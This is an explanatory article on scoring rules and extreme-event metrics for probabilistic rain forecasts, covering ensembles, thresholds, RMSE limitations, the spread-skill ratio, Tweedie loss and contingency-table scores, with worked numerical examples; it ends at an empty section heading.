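# Scoring Rules and Extreme-Event Metrics for Precipitation Forecasts

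## How rain forecasts are issued and checked

Precipitation forecast verification compares rain forecasts with the rain that later fell. Weather services use it to choose between models, and researchers use it to rank new models against old ones. The result is usually a score, computed from the forecasts and observations with a fixed formula and averaged over many places and times. Many rain forecasts now give probabilities instead of single amounts, and the several formulas for scoring them do not always give the same model the best score. This disagreement matters most for extreme rain, which can cause much of the damage but have little effect on the average score because it is rare.

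### Why rain is hard to score

At most places, the rain total is exactly zero in most hours, so a forecast of "no rain" is right most of the time without any skill. Totals above zero are mostly small, with a long tail of rare, large amounts. Pendergrass and Knutti found in *The Uneven Nature of Daily Precipitation and Its Change* that half of a year's precipitation at the median weather station falls in the wettest 12 days. Snider (2018) reports in *Half of the world's annual precipitation falls in just 12 days* that their data came from 185 stations, mostly in North America, Eurasia and Australia, and covered 1999 to 2014. A quarter of the annual total fell in six days.

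Damage is even more concentrated. *Research Sheds Light on Why the National Flood Insurance Program* (Society for Risk Analysis, 2025) reports that the eight largest storm clusters account for more than half of all claims to the US National Flood Insurance Program. Hurricanes drove all but one of them. Some of the water came from the sea, as in Katrina and Sandy, so the figure overstates the damage from rain alone. However, the same research team, led by Adam Nayak of Columbia University, also analysed millions of claims from 1978 to 2020 and found that the rain behind them had an average return period of under five years. Much damaging rain is therefore uncommon but not record-breaking, and a test confined to the very largest storms would leave it out.

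### From ensemble members to probabilities

An ensemble is a set of forecasts, called members, for the same time and place. Together, the members represent a probability distribution. Forecasting centres run ensembles because a slight change in the starting state can lead to quite different weather within days (Lock, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026, *TIGGE at 20*).

Suppose ten members give these daily totals for one town, in millimetres: 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 5, 8, 14, 31 and 62. The cumulative distribution function (CDF), F(z), is the share of members at or below z mm, so F(0) is 0.4 and F(10) is 0.7. The exceedance probability, 1 − F(z), is the share above z mm, so there is a 30% chance of more than 10 mm and a 10% chance of more than 50 mm.

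Counting members in this way gives only coarse probabilities. With 20 members, as in *How Wet-Biased Datasets Shape the Training and Mislead the Evaluation* (2026), a probability can take only 21 values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. With 50 members, the smallest probability above zero is 2%, twice the long-run frequency of a one-in-a-hundred event. A forecaster can avoid these steps by fitting a smooth curve. *High-resolution Calibrated Probabilistic Hourly Precipitation from a Deterministic Forecast* (2026) assigns probability p₀ to zero precipitation and fits the wet amounts with a blend of two gamma distributions, which are skewed curves with a long right-hand tail. The chance of exceeding a threshold is then (1 − p₀) times the share of the wet curve above it. If p₀ is 0.7 and a tenth of the wet curve lies above 25 mm, the chance of more than 25 mm is 3%. However, the far tail then depends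 on the assumed shape of the curve, in the range with the fewest data to check it.

Ensemble members can also come from a single forecast. Loveday and Hertneky (2025), in *Evaluating extreme precipitation forecasts*, treated the forecast's grid cells around a rain gauge as equally likely members. A forecaster does much the same by eye when a map shows a storm slightly to one side of a town.

### How models produce the members

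Physics-based models solve equations for the atmosphere, and their members differ because the forecasting centre disturbs the starting state and the model itself. ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2026) describes the system at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which runs 50 disturbed forecasts and one undisturbed forecast twice a day, out to 15 days. The centre estimates the current state of the atmosphere 50 times, each time adding random noise to the observations. Experiments showed that these estimates alone did not reliably sample the starting uncertainty, so the centre also adds the disturbance patterns that grow fastest over the next 48 hours. During the run, it randomly varies 27 uncertain elements in the parts of the model that approximate processes such as convection, cloud and turbulence.

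Machine-learning models can use random numbers to make ensemble members differ. In *AIFS-CRPS*, Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network that receives fresh random noise for each member at each six-hour step and uses it to predict one possible next state. During training, they had the network produce two or four members from the same starting state. They adjusted it to reduce a loss based on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares the members, taken together as a distribution, with the state that followed. The trained network can produce as many members as computing time allows.

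A diffusion model makes a forecast by repeatedly refining noise. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) starts each 12-hour step with a field of pure noise, which its network refines into a sharp weather map using the two previous weather states as a guide. Thirty such steps make a 15-day forecast, and a new set of noise fields produces another ensemble member. This takes more computing time than a CRPS-trained model, because a diffusion model must run its network many times per member and step instead of once. Researchers have begun to combine the two approaches. *Proper Scoring Rule-based Diffusion for Probabilistic Weather Forecasting* (Park, Nam and colleagues, 2026) added denoising tasks to the training of a CRPS-trained model, which still produced each member in a single pass.

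AIFS-CRPS and GenCast also start their members from perturbed initial states, so their spread doesn't come only from the random numbers. A score computed from the members depends only on their values and the observation, regardless of how the members were generated.

### Fixed thresholds and local percentiles

Scoring forecasts of extreme rain requires deciding which amounts count as extreme. One option is to use the same threshold everywhere, such as 50 mm in a day. Another is to use a climatological percentile for each location, which is the amount that a given share of past observations there did not exceed.

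A hypothetical dry town has 4,000 daily rainfall totals on record, about eleven years, of which 800 are above zero. Its 99th percentile is 22 mm, so 40 days exceed the local threshold, while only three exceed the fixed threshold of 50 mm. A day with 30 mm is therefore extreme under the local rule but not under the fixed one. On a wet coast where the 99th percentile is 70 mm, a day with 60 mm is extreme only under the fixed rule. The local threshold also depends on whether dry days are included. The town's 40 extreme days are 1% of all days but 5% of wet days, so computing the 99th percentile from wet days alone would give a higher threshold and eight events instead of 40.

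A fixed threshold can leave very few extreme cases to test. *MZ-Rain* (2026), which tests a model for short-range forecasts at six stations, defines extreme rain as a rate above 50 mm per hour. Only one station had any such cases in the test data, so the result for extreme rain applies only to that station. Local percentiles provide events at every station, but some of those events are too light to worry anyone. They are also more frequent than the percentiles suggest. Loveday and Hertneky used the 99th and 99.9th percentiles of six-hour totals at each US station. A year has about 1,460 six-hour periods, so about 15 a year exceed the 99th percentile and one or two exceed the 99.9th. Rain with a return period of several years is well above both thresholds.

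### Calibration, sharpness and proper scores

Calibration is agreement between forecast probabilities and how often the events happen. For example, heavy rain should fall on about a fifth of the occasions when its forecast probability is 20%. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecast distribution is, and it does not depend on the observed weather. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) propose aiming for the sharpest possible forecast subject to calibration.

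Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. If heavy rain falls on 10% of days, a forecaster who announces 10% every day is calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days are more likely to have heavy rain. Gneiting and colleagues showed this by simulating four forecasters on 10,000 occasions. One knew the true distribution each time, one always issued the long-run distribution, and two made deliberate errors. A standard calibration check records where each outcome falls within its forecast distribution and looks for an even spread. The spread was essentially even for all four forecasters.

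The equivalent check for ensembles is the rank histogram, which shows whether the observation falls equally often at each rank among the sorted members. When the observation and all the members are zero, the observation has no meaningful rank. *How Wet-Biased Datasets Shape the Training and Mislead the Evaluation* drops such cases and breaks the remaining ties at random. The handling of ties can affect the diagnosis. *CSU-PCAST* (2025) reports that observations fall too often in the lowest ranks of GEFS, the US global ensemble, especially at short range. That pattern suggests that the members are too wet, but ties at zero would produce the same pattern if an analyst gave every tied observation the lowest rank.

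A scoring rule combines calibration and sharpness in one number. It is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) write this as an inequality in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, for scores where lower is better. If the forecaster believes the distribution G, the expected score under G of reporting G is no higher than that of reporting any other distribution F. The rule is strictly proper if only G reaches the minimum.

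The Brier score for a yes/no event, such as more than 50 mm in a day, is (p − x)². Here p is the forecast probability, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Let q be the probability the forecaster believes. The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on p. The squared term is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so forecasters minimize their expected score only by reporting their true belief q, which makes the Brier score strictly proper. Replacing the square with the absolute difference |p − x| removes this property. The expected score becomes q + p(1 − 2q), which falls as p falls whenever q is below one half. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 30% would then get the best expected score by announcing 0%.

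A proper score can still be insensitive to rare events. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, point out that under the Brier score a forecast of zero has a better expected score than any forecast above twice the true probability. If the true chance of extreme rain is 1%, the perfect forecast has an expected score of 0.0099, a forecast of 0% has 0.0100 and a forecast of 3% has 0.0103. A model that always forecasts 0% therefore scores within about 1% of the perfect forecast, and better than a model that overstates the risk threefold. In a finite test, chance can easily reverse the ranking when the differences are this small.

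The logarithmic score is also proper, but it gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of 0% when the event occurs. This suits ensembles poorly, because they give exactly 0% whenever no member exceeds the threshold.

### What counts as the rain that fell

Every score also needs an observation, and the "truth" in rain verification comes from four kinds of source.

Gauges measure rain directly, but only at their own locations, and their records need cleaning. Loveday and Hertneky built six-hour totals from one-minute readings at US stations. They removed values above world rainfall records and treated a total as missing if it had fewer than five hours of valid data. Radar covers wide areas in fine detail, but it measures echo strength, which analysts must convert into a rain rate.

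Satellite estimates cover the oceans and the many countries without radar. *CSU-PCAST* treats one of them, NASA's IMERG, as the truth. But IMERG can differ from radar where the rain is heaviest. *Video Diffusion for Satellite-based High-Dynamical-Fidelity Precipitation (HiDFiP) Field Generation* (2026) describes a model that generates rain fields from satellite data. Even the average of its ensemble members, which smooths out peaks, was much closer to the US radar product MRMS than IMERG was. A forecast that matched IMERG perfectly would also reproduce IMERG's errors in heavy rain.

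A reanalysis is a reconstruction of past weather that combines a forecast model with observations. The most widely used is ECMWF's ERA5, which has no gaps and a grid spacing of about 30 km. Researchers trust its rain data less than its other variables. Price and colleagues left precipitation out of GenCast's main results because they lacked confidence in the ERA5 data, and Loveday and Hertneky chose gauges partly because ERA5 is too dry over the United States. Loveday and Hertneky also note that most global machine-learning models learn from ERA5, so a model can reproduce ERA5's errors and still score well when checked against ERA5. *Calibrated Predictive Distributions from Sample-Based Generators* (2026) still uses ERA5 as the truth for 3,649 ECMWF ensemble forecasts of daily rain.

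These sources also differ in the size of the area they describe. A gauge samples a patch of ground smaller than a table top, while a model or reanalysis value usually represents the average over a grid cell. If a storm drops 80 mm on a tenth of a cell and 5 mm on the rest, the cell average is 12.5 mm, but a gauge under the core reads 80 mm and a gauge anywhere else reads 5 mm. A model that forecast the cell average perfectly would miss the 50 mm event at the first gauge and over-forecast at the second. Averaging flattens peaks, so grid-cell values have smaller extremes than gauge readings, and the difference grows with cell size.

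The chance of heavy rain somewhere in an area is normally higher than the chance at any one point inside it, so an area forecast can appear too high when checked against single points. *Radar Maxima* (2025) found that a forecast product scaled up to areas drastically over-predicted the rain observed at single grid points, and attributed this to the pointwise check.

Thresholds have the same problem. Many US stations lacked a long enough record, so Loveday and Hertneky took their local percentiles from ERA5 and applied them to gauge readings. ERA5 gives cell averages and is too dry, so these thresholds were probably too low, and the gauges would then have exceeded the "99th percentile" more often than once in a hundred periods. Both models in the comparison were scored against the same thresholds, but the events were probably less extreme than those above the gauges' true 99th percentile.

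## What the error of the ensemble mean leaves out

The simplest way to score an ensemble is to compare the average of its members, the ensemble mean, with the observation. The usual measure is the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between forecast and observation. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) surveyed forecasting papers and found that squared error was the most popular score in academic work. But averaging discards all information about how the members differ, so an ensemble in which some members forecast a flood can get the same RMSE as one in which none do.

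### Variance plus squared bias

Let Y be the rain that falls, with mean μ and variance σ² given everything the forecaster could know in advance, and let m be the ensemble mean. The error m − Y equals (m − μ) − (Y − μ). Squaring it gives a cross term, which averages to zero because Y − μ does. The expected squared error is therefore

E[(m − Y)²] = (m − μ)² + σ².

The first term is the squared bias, and the second is the variance of the outcome, which no forecast can reduce. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) derives the same formula and concludes that the score is proper but not strictly proper, because every distribution with the right mean has the same expected score as the true distribution.

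Suppose that 5 mm of rain falls on nine days in ten at some town and 105 mm on the tenth, and that nothing tells the forecaster beforehand which day will bring the flood. The mean is 15 mm. The variance is 0.9 × 10² + 0.1 × 90² = 900, so the standard deviation is 30 mm. Three forecasters issue the same ten-member ensemble every day:

| Ensemble | Members | Ensemble mean | Bias | RMSE | Forecast chance of over 100 mm |
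|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ten at 15 mm | 15 mm | 0 | 30 mm | 0% |
| B | nine at 5 mm, one at 105 mm | 15 mm | 0 | 30 mm | 10% |
| C | ten at 105 mm | 105 mm | 90 mm | 94.9 mm | 100% |

Ensemble B matches the true distribution. Ensemble A predicts an amount that never falls and gives no chance of a flood, yet its mean has the same RMSE as B's. Only C has a higher RMSE, because its squared bias adds 8,100 to the mean squared error, on top of the variance of 900.

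RMSE responds strongly to extreme days. In this example, the flood day contributes 810 of the 900 units of squared error for both A and B. But RMSE does not measure the probability that the ensemble gave to the flood. Even a forecaster who puts all ten members at 5 mm, and so shifts the mean by 10 mm, gets an RMSE of 31.6 mm, about 5% worse than the perfect forecast.

Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) point out in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently, even with unlimited data. The fact that squared error is proper is therefore little reassurance when none of the competing models is perfect.

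### Correcting for the number of members

The ten members of B match the true distribution exactly, whereas a real ensemble is closer to a random sample. The mean of N independent draws has a variance equal to the variance of the forecast distribution divided by N, and this adds to the expected squared error.

The mean of ten members drawn at random from the true distribution in the example would have an expected squared error of 900 + 90 = 990 mm², or an RMSE of 31.5 mm. The RMSE would be 30.3 mm with fifty members and 42.4 mm with one. Ensemble A would still have an RMSE of 30 mm, because its identical members have no sampling noise. A would therefore score better on uncorrected RMSE than a ten-member sample from the perfect forecast.

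The remedy is to subtract s²/N from the squared error, where s² is the sample variance of the members, computed with N − 1 in the denominator. The result estimates the error that the mean of an unlimited number of members would have. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (Subich, Husain and colleagues, 2025) applies this correction at each grid point before averaging over the map. The correction slightly improved the scores of the paper's sharper model relative to a smoother one, as expected if the sharper model's members differed more from each other. However, it only removes a penalty for spread and doesn't reward having the right spread, so A and the random sample would tie at 30 mm.

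### Why smoothing is optimal

Squared error also favours smooth forecasts over realistic ones. Subich and colleagues show this for a single variable. Measure the target Y as a departure from normal, scaled to have a variance of 1. Let the forecast X have standard deviation a, its amplitude, and correlation r with the target. Then

E[(X − Y)²] = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY] = a² + 1 − 2ar.

The derivative of the error with respect to a is 2a − 2r, which is zero at a = r. For any correlation r between 0 and 1, the error is smallest when the amplitude is r times the target's, and that minimum error is 1 − r².

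With a correlation of 0.5, a forecast with half the real amplitude has an expected squared error of 0.75. A forecast with the full amplitude has an error of 1, the same as a forecast that always predicts the average. At lower correlations, the full-amplitude forecast does worse than the constant one.

The small features on a weather map are usually the least predictable, so a model trained on squared error flattens them most, and more so as the forecast gets longer. Subich and colleagues measured this in GraphCast, a machine-learning model from Google DeepMind. In its five-day forecasts, features about 1,250 km across had already lost a quarter of their energy (the square of their amplitude). During training, the model's amplitude at a wavelength of about 400 km closely followed its correlation with the truth, as the formula predicts.

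The team then retrained GraphCast with a loss that penalizes wrong amplitude and poor correlation separately, so that flattening a feature no longer offsets the penalty for misplacing it. The new version placed tropical cyclones about as accurately as the old one but no longer underestimated their strength by a growing margin. The ensemble-mean error barely changed for most variables, while the CRPS, which scores the whole distribution, improved.

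Subich and colleagues' derivation explains why squared error flattens forecasts, but their new loss did not carry over well to rain. The CRPS for rain became worse at short lead times and improved only slightly at long ones. They attribute this to the loss splitting a map into waves, which suits quantities that vary smoothly around an average. Rain is patchy and can't be negative.

### The double penalty

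Squared error can penalize a realistically detailed forecast twice for misplacing one storm. Suppose that 50 mm of rain is certain to fall on one of two grid cells, each equally likely, and that the other stays dry. A forecaster who predicts the storm in the wrong cell gets a squared error of 50² for missing the rain where it fell and another 50² for predicting rain where there was none. Meteorologists call this the double penalty.

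| Forecast | Squared error if the storm hits cell 1 | If it hits cell 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 mm in cell 1, none in cell 2 | 0 | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| No rain in either cell | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 25 mm in both cells | 1,250 | 1,250 | 1,250 |

Forecasting a realistic storm in one cell scores no better on average than forecasting no storm, and it scores worse if the forecaster has less than an even chance of choosing the right cell. The best-scoring forecast is 25 mm in both cells, which is the average of the two possible outcomes but can't occur. That forecast would give no warning to anyone watching for 50 mm.

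Averaging an ensemble blurs the forecast, even when each member looks realistic. Blurring tends to lower squared error, so comparing one model's ensemble mean with another model's single forecast favours the first even when both models are equally good at predicting weather. Machine-learning models trained on squared error gain a similar advantage over physics-based models, which produce sharp storms and are penalised for each one they misplace.

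### What the spread-skill ratio adds

Ensembles A and B have the same mean but very different spread. Forecasters therefore often report a second number beside RMSE, the spread-skill ratio, which divides the typical spread of the members by the RMSE of their mean. The idea is that if the observation behaves like one more member, it should on average lie about as far from the ensemble mean as the members do. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, give the exact relation for n members with sample variance s²:

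E[(m − Y)²] = ((n + 1)/n) × E[s²].

The extra 1/n is the sampling noise of the mean. Moving the factor across gives the ratio in its usual form,

SSR = √[((n + 1)/n) × average s² / average (m − y)²].

A ratio below 1 suggests too little spread, and a ratio above 1 suggests too much. *Stress-Testing Dynamical and Generative Downscaling Using Subseasonal Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2026) writes the factor as (N + 1)/(N − 1) because it computes the variance by dividing by N. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) instead subtracts the variance divided by the number of members from the error in the denominator. Both versions equal 1 under the same condition but otherwise differ somewhat, so ratios from small ensembles are not directly comparable between papers that use different versions.

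The ratio shows the problem with ensemble A, whose spread is zero. B has a spread of 30 mm and an error of 30 mm, so its ratio is 1 (with no sampling correction, since its members match the true distribution exactly). But the ratio uses only the mean and the variance. An ensemble with eight members at 0 mm and two at 75 mm also has a mean of 15 mm and a standard deviation of 30 mm. Its RMSE is 30 mm and its ratio is 1, the same as B's. Yet it gives a 20% chance of more than 50 mm, compared with 10% for B, and no chance of more than 100 mm.

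Dirkson and Buehner show that a ratio of 1 does not even guarantee that the variances are right, because errors in variance and correlation can cancel. They list three conditions that a reliable ensemble must meet over many forecasts, apart from the shape of its distribution: each member must have the same mean as the truth, each must have the same variance as the truth, and the members must correlate with each other as strongly as they correlate with the truth.

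For example, suppose the members of a large unbiased ensemble have a standard deviation of 1.2 over many forecasts, while the truth has a standard deviation of 1. The members correlate at 0.5 with each other but at only 0.417 with the truth. The variance within the ensemble averages 1.44 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.72. The mean squared error of the ensemble mean is 0.72 + 1 − 2 × 0.417 × 1.2, which is also 0.72. The ratio of variance to squared error is therefore 1, even though the members vary too much and correlate more with each other than with the truth.

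In idealised experiments with normally distributed variables, Dirkson and Buehner found that the rank histogram, which checks whether observations are spread evenly among the members, did not reveal this error either. When the ensemble mean was far from average, the truth tended to be among the least extreme members if the members varied too much, and was consistently among the most extreme if they varied too little. These results may not transfer exactly to rain, which is not normally distributed, but warnings depend on forecasts for days that are far from average.

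Bias can also make an ensemble appear to have too little spread, because it raises the error in the denominator. A forecasting centre that responded by adding spread could make the forecasts worse. Many centres tune their ensembles with this diagnostic, and developers of new models cite it as evidence of quality. *FourCastNet 3* (2025), which describes a machine-learning ensemble, treats values near 1 as a sign of good calibration, although it also uses rank histograms.

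### Averaging radar forecasts over Korea

In *Diffusion-Based Refinement for Kilometer-Scale Probabilistic Precipitation Nowcasting*, Park, Song and colleagues (2026) report how the scores change as an ensemble grows. One model produces a single radar-based forecast for the next hour on a 4 km grid, and a diffusion model trained for the task turns that forecast into an ensemble by adding corrections and 1 km detail. The test covered 52,325 forecasts from 2023 over the Korean Peninsula.

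They computed RMSE from the average of the members and CRPS from the members themselves. For heavy rain they used the critical success index (CSI), which is hits divided by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms. It did not come from the averaged rain field, in which peaks would have been flattened. Instead, a grid cell counted as an alarm if at least 30% of the members exceeded the threshold. The results for 60 minutes ahead were:

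| Members | RMSE, mm/h (4 km grid) | CRPS (4 km) | CSI at 10 mm/h (4 km) | CSI at 40 mm/h (4 km) | CSI at 40 mm/h (1 km) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.637 | 0.138 | 0.169 | 0.047 | 0.026 |
| 10 | 0.983 | 0.076 | 0.258 | 0.088 | 0.038 |
| 30 | 0.922 | 0.071 | 0.280 | 0.080 | 0.021 |

Increasing the ensemble from one member to ten improved every score. Increasing it from ten to 30 reduced RMSE and CRPS by a further 6% each, but the CSI for the heaviest rain fell by 9% on the 4 km grid and by almost half on the 1 km grid, where 30 members did worse than one. A separate test on French radar data showed the same pattern at its highest threshold. The paper describes skill as improving consistently with ensemble size, which is not true of the heaviest rain an hour ahead. Ten minutes ahead, when the position of a storm is much easier to predict, the CSI at 40 mm/h on the 4 km grid kept rising,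 from 0.227 with one member to 0.283 with ten and 0.323 with 30.

The decline in CSI is probably due to the rule that raises an alarm when at least 30% of members exceed the rain threshold. Suppose the model gives a cell a 20% chance of exceeding 40 mm/h. At least three of ten random members will exceed it about 32% of the time, but at least nine of 30 will do so only about 13% of the time. A larger ensemble estimates the 20% more accurately, so it stays below the 30% criterion more reliably. This means fewer hits if the heaviest rain seldom reaches a forecast probability of 30%. Park and colleagues found that the best criterion for CSI fell as the rain threshold rose, but they kept 30% throughout. The fall in CSI may therefore reflect the fixed criterion and not a loss of information in the larger ensemble.

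The headline results depend just as much on the choice of threshold. In two severe events, the 30-member alarm detected 38% and 47% of the cells with at least 10 mm/h that the original model had missed at a one-hour lead time. Over the whole year at 40 mm/h, it detected 6% of the cells the original had missed and lost 52% of the original's correct detections. Its CSI on the 4 km grid was still about twice the original's (0.080 against 0.038), largely because it removed 83% of the false alarms.

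RMSE falls about as much as sampling theory predicts. If the squared error equals a constant plus the average member variance divided by N, the RMSEs for one and 30 members imply a constant of 0.79 and a variance of 1.89. The formula then predicts an RMSE of 0.99 for ten members, compared with the reported 0.98. Much of the apparent gain from averaging therefore comes from removing random noise that the diffusion model added.

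The same two numbers give a spread-skill ratio of about 1.55, which indicates far too much spread. But in the study's rank histogram for forecasts an hour ahead, the observed rain exceeded all 30 members 2.3 times as often as it would in a calibrated ensemble, and Park and colleagues conclude that the spread is too small. Part of the conflict may arise because the histogram covers only places where rain fell or the original model predicted it, while the RMSE covers the whole radar area. A few members with very heavy rain in the wrong places could explain more of it, since they would greatly raise the variance without widening the ensemble's range elsewhere.

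### The case against RMSE as a training target

Most machine-learning models for rain learn by minimising squared error or its root. Hunt (2025), in *Stop using root-mean-square error as a precipitation target!*, argues that this is a poor choice because it amounts to assuming that errors are normally distributed, and so equally likely in both directions. Rainfall has many zeros and a long tail, so it doesn't fit this assumption. According to Hunt, models trained on squared error can predict negative rain, handle dry periods badly and be penalised too little for missing rare heavy events.

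Hunt proposes a loss based on the Tweedie family of distributions, in which the variance is proportional to the mean raised to a power p. For p between 1 and 2, such a distribution has a spike at zero and a skewed curve for positive amounts. The loss for a forecast m and an observation y is

d(y, m) = 2 ∫ (y − t) / tᵖ dt, taken from t = m to t = y.

Setting p to 0 gives squared error, but Hunt's estimates of p were all well above 0: 1.18 for five-minute gauge totals in Reading, between 1.57 and 1.85 for daily totals at the sites studied, and close to 2 for monthly totals. With p = 1.5, predicting 10 mm when 20 mm falls is penalized about 1.4 times as heavily as predicting 20 mm when 10 mm falls, whereas squared error penalizes both mistakes equally.

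Two experiments compared the losses on otherwise identical models. In the first, the models added detail to coarse rain maps around Beijing. They had nearly the same error in wet areas and identified dry areas about equally well, but the share of rain above the 99th percentile that the model also predicted to be above it rose from 0.504 to 0.602. In the second, a model predicted satellite-estimated rain around Kolkata. The Tweedie loss cut the average absolute error in wet areas by 2% for forecasts half an hour ahead and by 16% for forecasts two hours ahead.

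The evidence is encouraging but limited. Hunt's main results for each city come from a single month, August 2018. The Beijing comparison does not report false-alarm figures at the 99th percentile. A model can catch more extreme rain simply by predicting it more often, although the similar wet-area errors make a large increase in such predictions unlikely. Both models in each pair had an output layer that prevented negative rain, so the experiments could not test the complaint about negative values.

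The Tweedie loss has the same ideal forecast as squared error. Its derivative with respect to m is −2(y − m)/mᵖ, which averages to zero when m equals the mean of y. In the town with a flood every tenth day, a perfectly trained model would predict 15 mm under either loss. The benefit must therefore come from how a model learns with limited data and capacity. Dividing by mᵖ gives less weight to errors where the model already predicts heavy rain, so a few violent storms dominate the training less.

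Squared error gives heavy rain plenty of weight. In the flood town, one day in ten accounts for 90% of the error, which is hard to reconcile with the complaint that squared error gives heavy rain too little weight and supports critics who object that it lets extreme events dominate the results. But when a storm is unpredictable, the forecast with the best expected squared error is still a smooth field with no storm in it.

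Switching to the average absolute error would not help. *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* (2023) explains that, for skewed distributions in general, squared error rewards reporting the mean and absolute error rewards reporting the median. The median in the flood town is 5 mm. Predicting it every day gives an average absolute error of 10 mm, against 18 mm for predicting the mean, so minimizing absolute error would move the forecast further from the flood amount. Subich and colleagues also retrained GraphCast on absolute error and found that this sharpened medium-sized features somewhat but still smoothed the fine ones too much.

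### When the mean is the right forecast

Taggart and Loveday (2026) argue for the mean in *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour*. They start from the fact that no single number can represent a whole distribution. In their example of a shower system with a 65% chance of rain, the mean is 2.9 mm, the median 2.5 mm and the 90th percentile 7.0 mm. Each is a reasonable forecast for some users, so the evaluator should first decide which one to ask for and then use a score that rewards it.

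Mean rainfall forecasts have the advantage that they can be summed to give the expected total over a week or a river catchment, however the rain at different times and places is related. In the flood town, the daily means add up to 150 mm over ten days, which is the correct long-run total, while the daily medians add up to only 50 mm. The mean also responds to changes in both the chance of rain and its intensity, while the median can stay the same when only the heavy end of the distribution changes.

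Evaluators who want the mean are not tied to squared error. The scores that reward it all have the form

S(x, y) = φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x),

where x is the forecast, y the observation and φ a convex function, meaning one that curves upwards. Squared error uses φ(t) = t², and the Tweedie loss is another case. Taggart and Loveday suggest a version that limits the influence of very large errors, while *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) constructs versions that emphasise a chosen range, such as heavy rain. The forecast enters all of them as a single number. If that number is the ensemble mean, A and B tie under every one, including those that emphasise heavy rain.

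Taggart and Loveday also accept that scores which strictly reward forecasting the mean may favour smooth fields, and so machine-learning models over physics-based ones. Where this is unwanted, they suggest scoring only whether the forecast falls in the same category as the observation, such as dry, light or heavy. The penalties are chosen so that the category containing the mean is still the best forecast, but moving closer to the mean within a category doesn't improve the score.

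Whether the missing tail matters depends on how a user's costs vary with the rain. A hydropower company that earns a fixed amount for each millimetre flowing into its reservoir can calculate its expected income equally well from A or B. But a city deciding each morning whether to close an underpass needs to know the chance of a flood. If a flood in an open underpass costs 20 times as much as a day's closure, the 10% chance in B makes the expected loss from leaving it open twice the cost of closing it, so the city should close it. Using A, the city would leave it open every day, and its average cost would be twice as high.

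## Scores built on heavy-rain thresholds and percentiles

Many scores for heavy rain turn the forecast into a yes or a no, as a city must when deciding whether to close an underpass. The evaluator chooses a threshold, such as 50 mm in a day, and counts how often the forecast and the observed rain exceeded it. The amount by which they exceeded it doesn't affect the score.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

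Each pair of forecast and observation falls into one cell of a contingency table:

| | Heavy rain fell | Heavy rain did not fall |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast yes | a (hits) | b (false alarms) |
| Forecast no | c (misses) | d (correct negatives) |

The four counts add up to n, and the base rate, p = (a + c)/n, is the share of occasions on which the event happened. Hogan, Ferro and colleagues (2010), in *Equitability Revisited*, give the usual scores:

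- critical success index: CSI = a / (a + b + c)
- equitable threat score: ETS = (a − r) / (a − r + b + c), where r = (a + b)(a + c)/n
- Heidke skill score: HSS = 2(ad − bc) / [(a + c)(c + d) + (a + b)(b + d)]
- frequency bias: B = (a + b) / (a + c)

CSI leaves out correct negatives, because a forecaster who never warns of a one-in-a-hundred event is right 99% of the time. ETS also subtracts r, the number of hits expected from issuing the same number of warnings at random. The Heidke score divides the gain in correct forecasts over chance by the largest possible gain. Frequency bias is the number of warnings divided by the number of events, so it can equal 1 even if every warning was for the wrong day.

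*Extremal Dependence Indices* (Ferro and Stephenson, 2011) uses an artificial set of 1,000 forecasts with 55 hits, 45 false alarms, 45 misses and 855 correct negatives. The CSI is 55/145, or 0.38. The same number of random warnings would produce ten hits on average, so the ETS is 45/135, or 0.33. The Heidke skill score (HSS) is 0.50 and the frequency bias is 1. ETS always equals HSS/(2 − HSS), so the two scores rank models identically and reporting both adds no information.

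CSI is also known as the threat score in weather papers, and Stephenson traces it to a proposal by Gilbert in 1884. Gilbert knew that its main weakness was that unskilled forecasters get different scores depending on how often they forecast the event. If the event happens on 10% of days, random warnings on 10% of days have a CSI of about 0.05, and a warning every day has a CSI of 0.10. ETS largely fixes this. Hogan and colleagues showed that random forecasts still have a slightly positive expected ETS, but it is below 0.01 once the sample size exceeds about 30.

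### How frequency bias limits CSI

A model that forecasts an event half as often as it happens must miss at least half the events, so its CSI can't exceed 0.5 even if every warning is correct. In general, CSI can't exceed the smaller of B and 1/B.

In *PARDIG* (2026), which presents a method for estimating rain from satellites, the frequency bias of both ERA5 and ECMWF's high-resolution forecast fell rapidly towards zero above 5 mm per hour. Their CSI must therefore also approach zero, no matter how accurately they place the rain. Light rain, by contrast, is often forecast too frequently. *CSU-PCAST* reports that the US ensemble GEFS predicted at least 0.1 mm in six hours about twice as often as the satellite data showed it, which by itself would limit CSI to about 0.5.

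A low CSI can come from rain forecast in the wrong place or from too few warnings. CSI and the frequency bias B together can separate these causes. The hit rate, which is the share of observed events that were forecast, equals CSI × (1 + B)/(1 + CSI). Dividing it by B gives the share of warnings that were correct.

### Fixed amounts, local percentiles and matched percentiles

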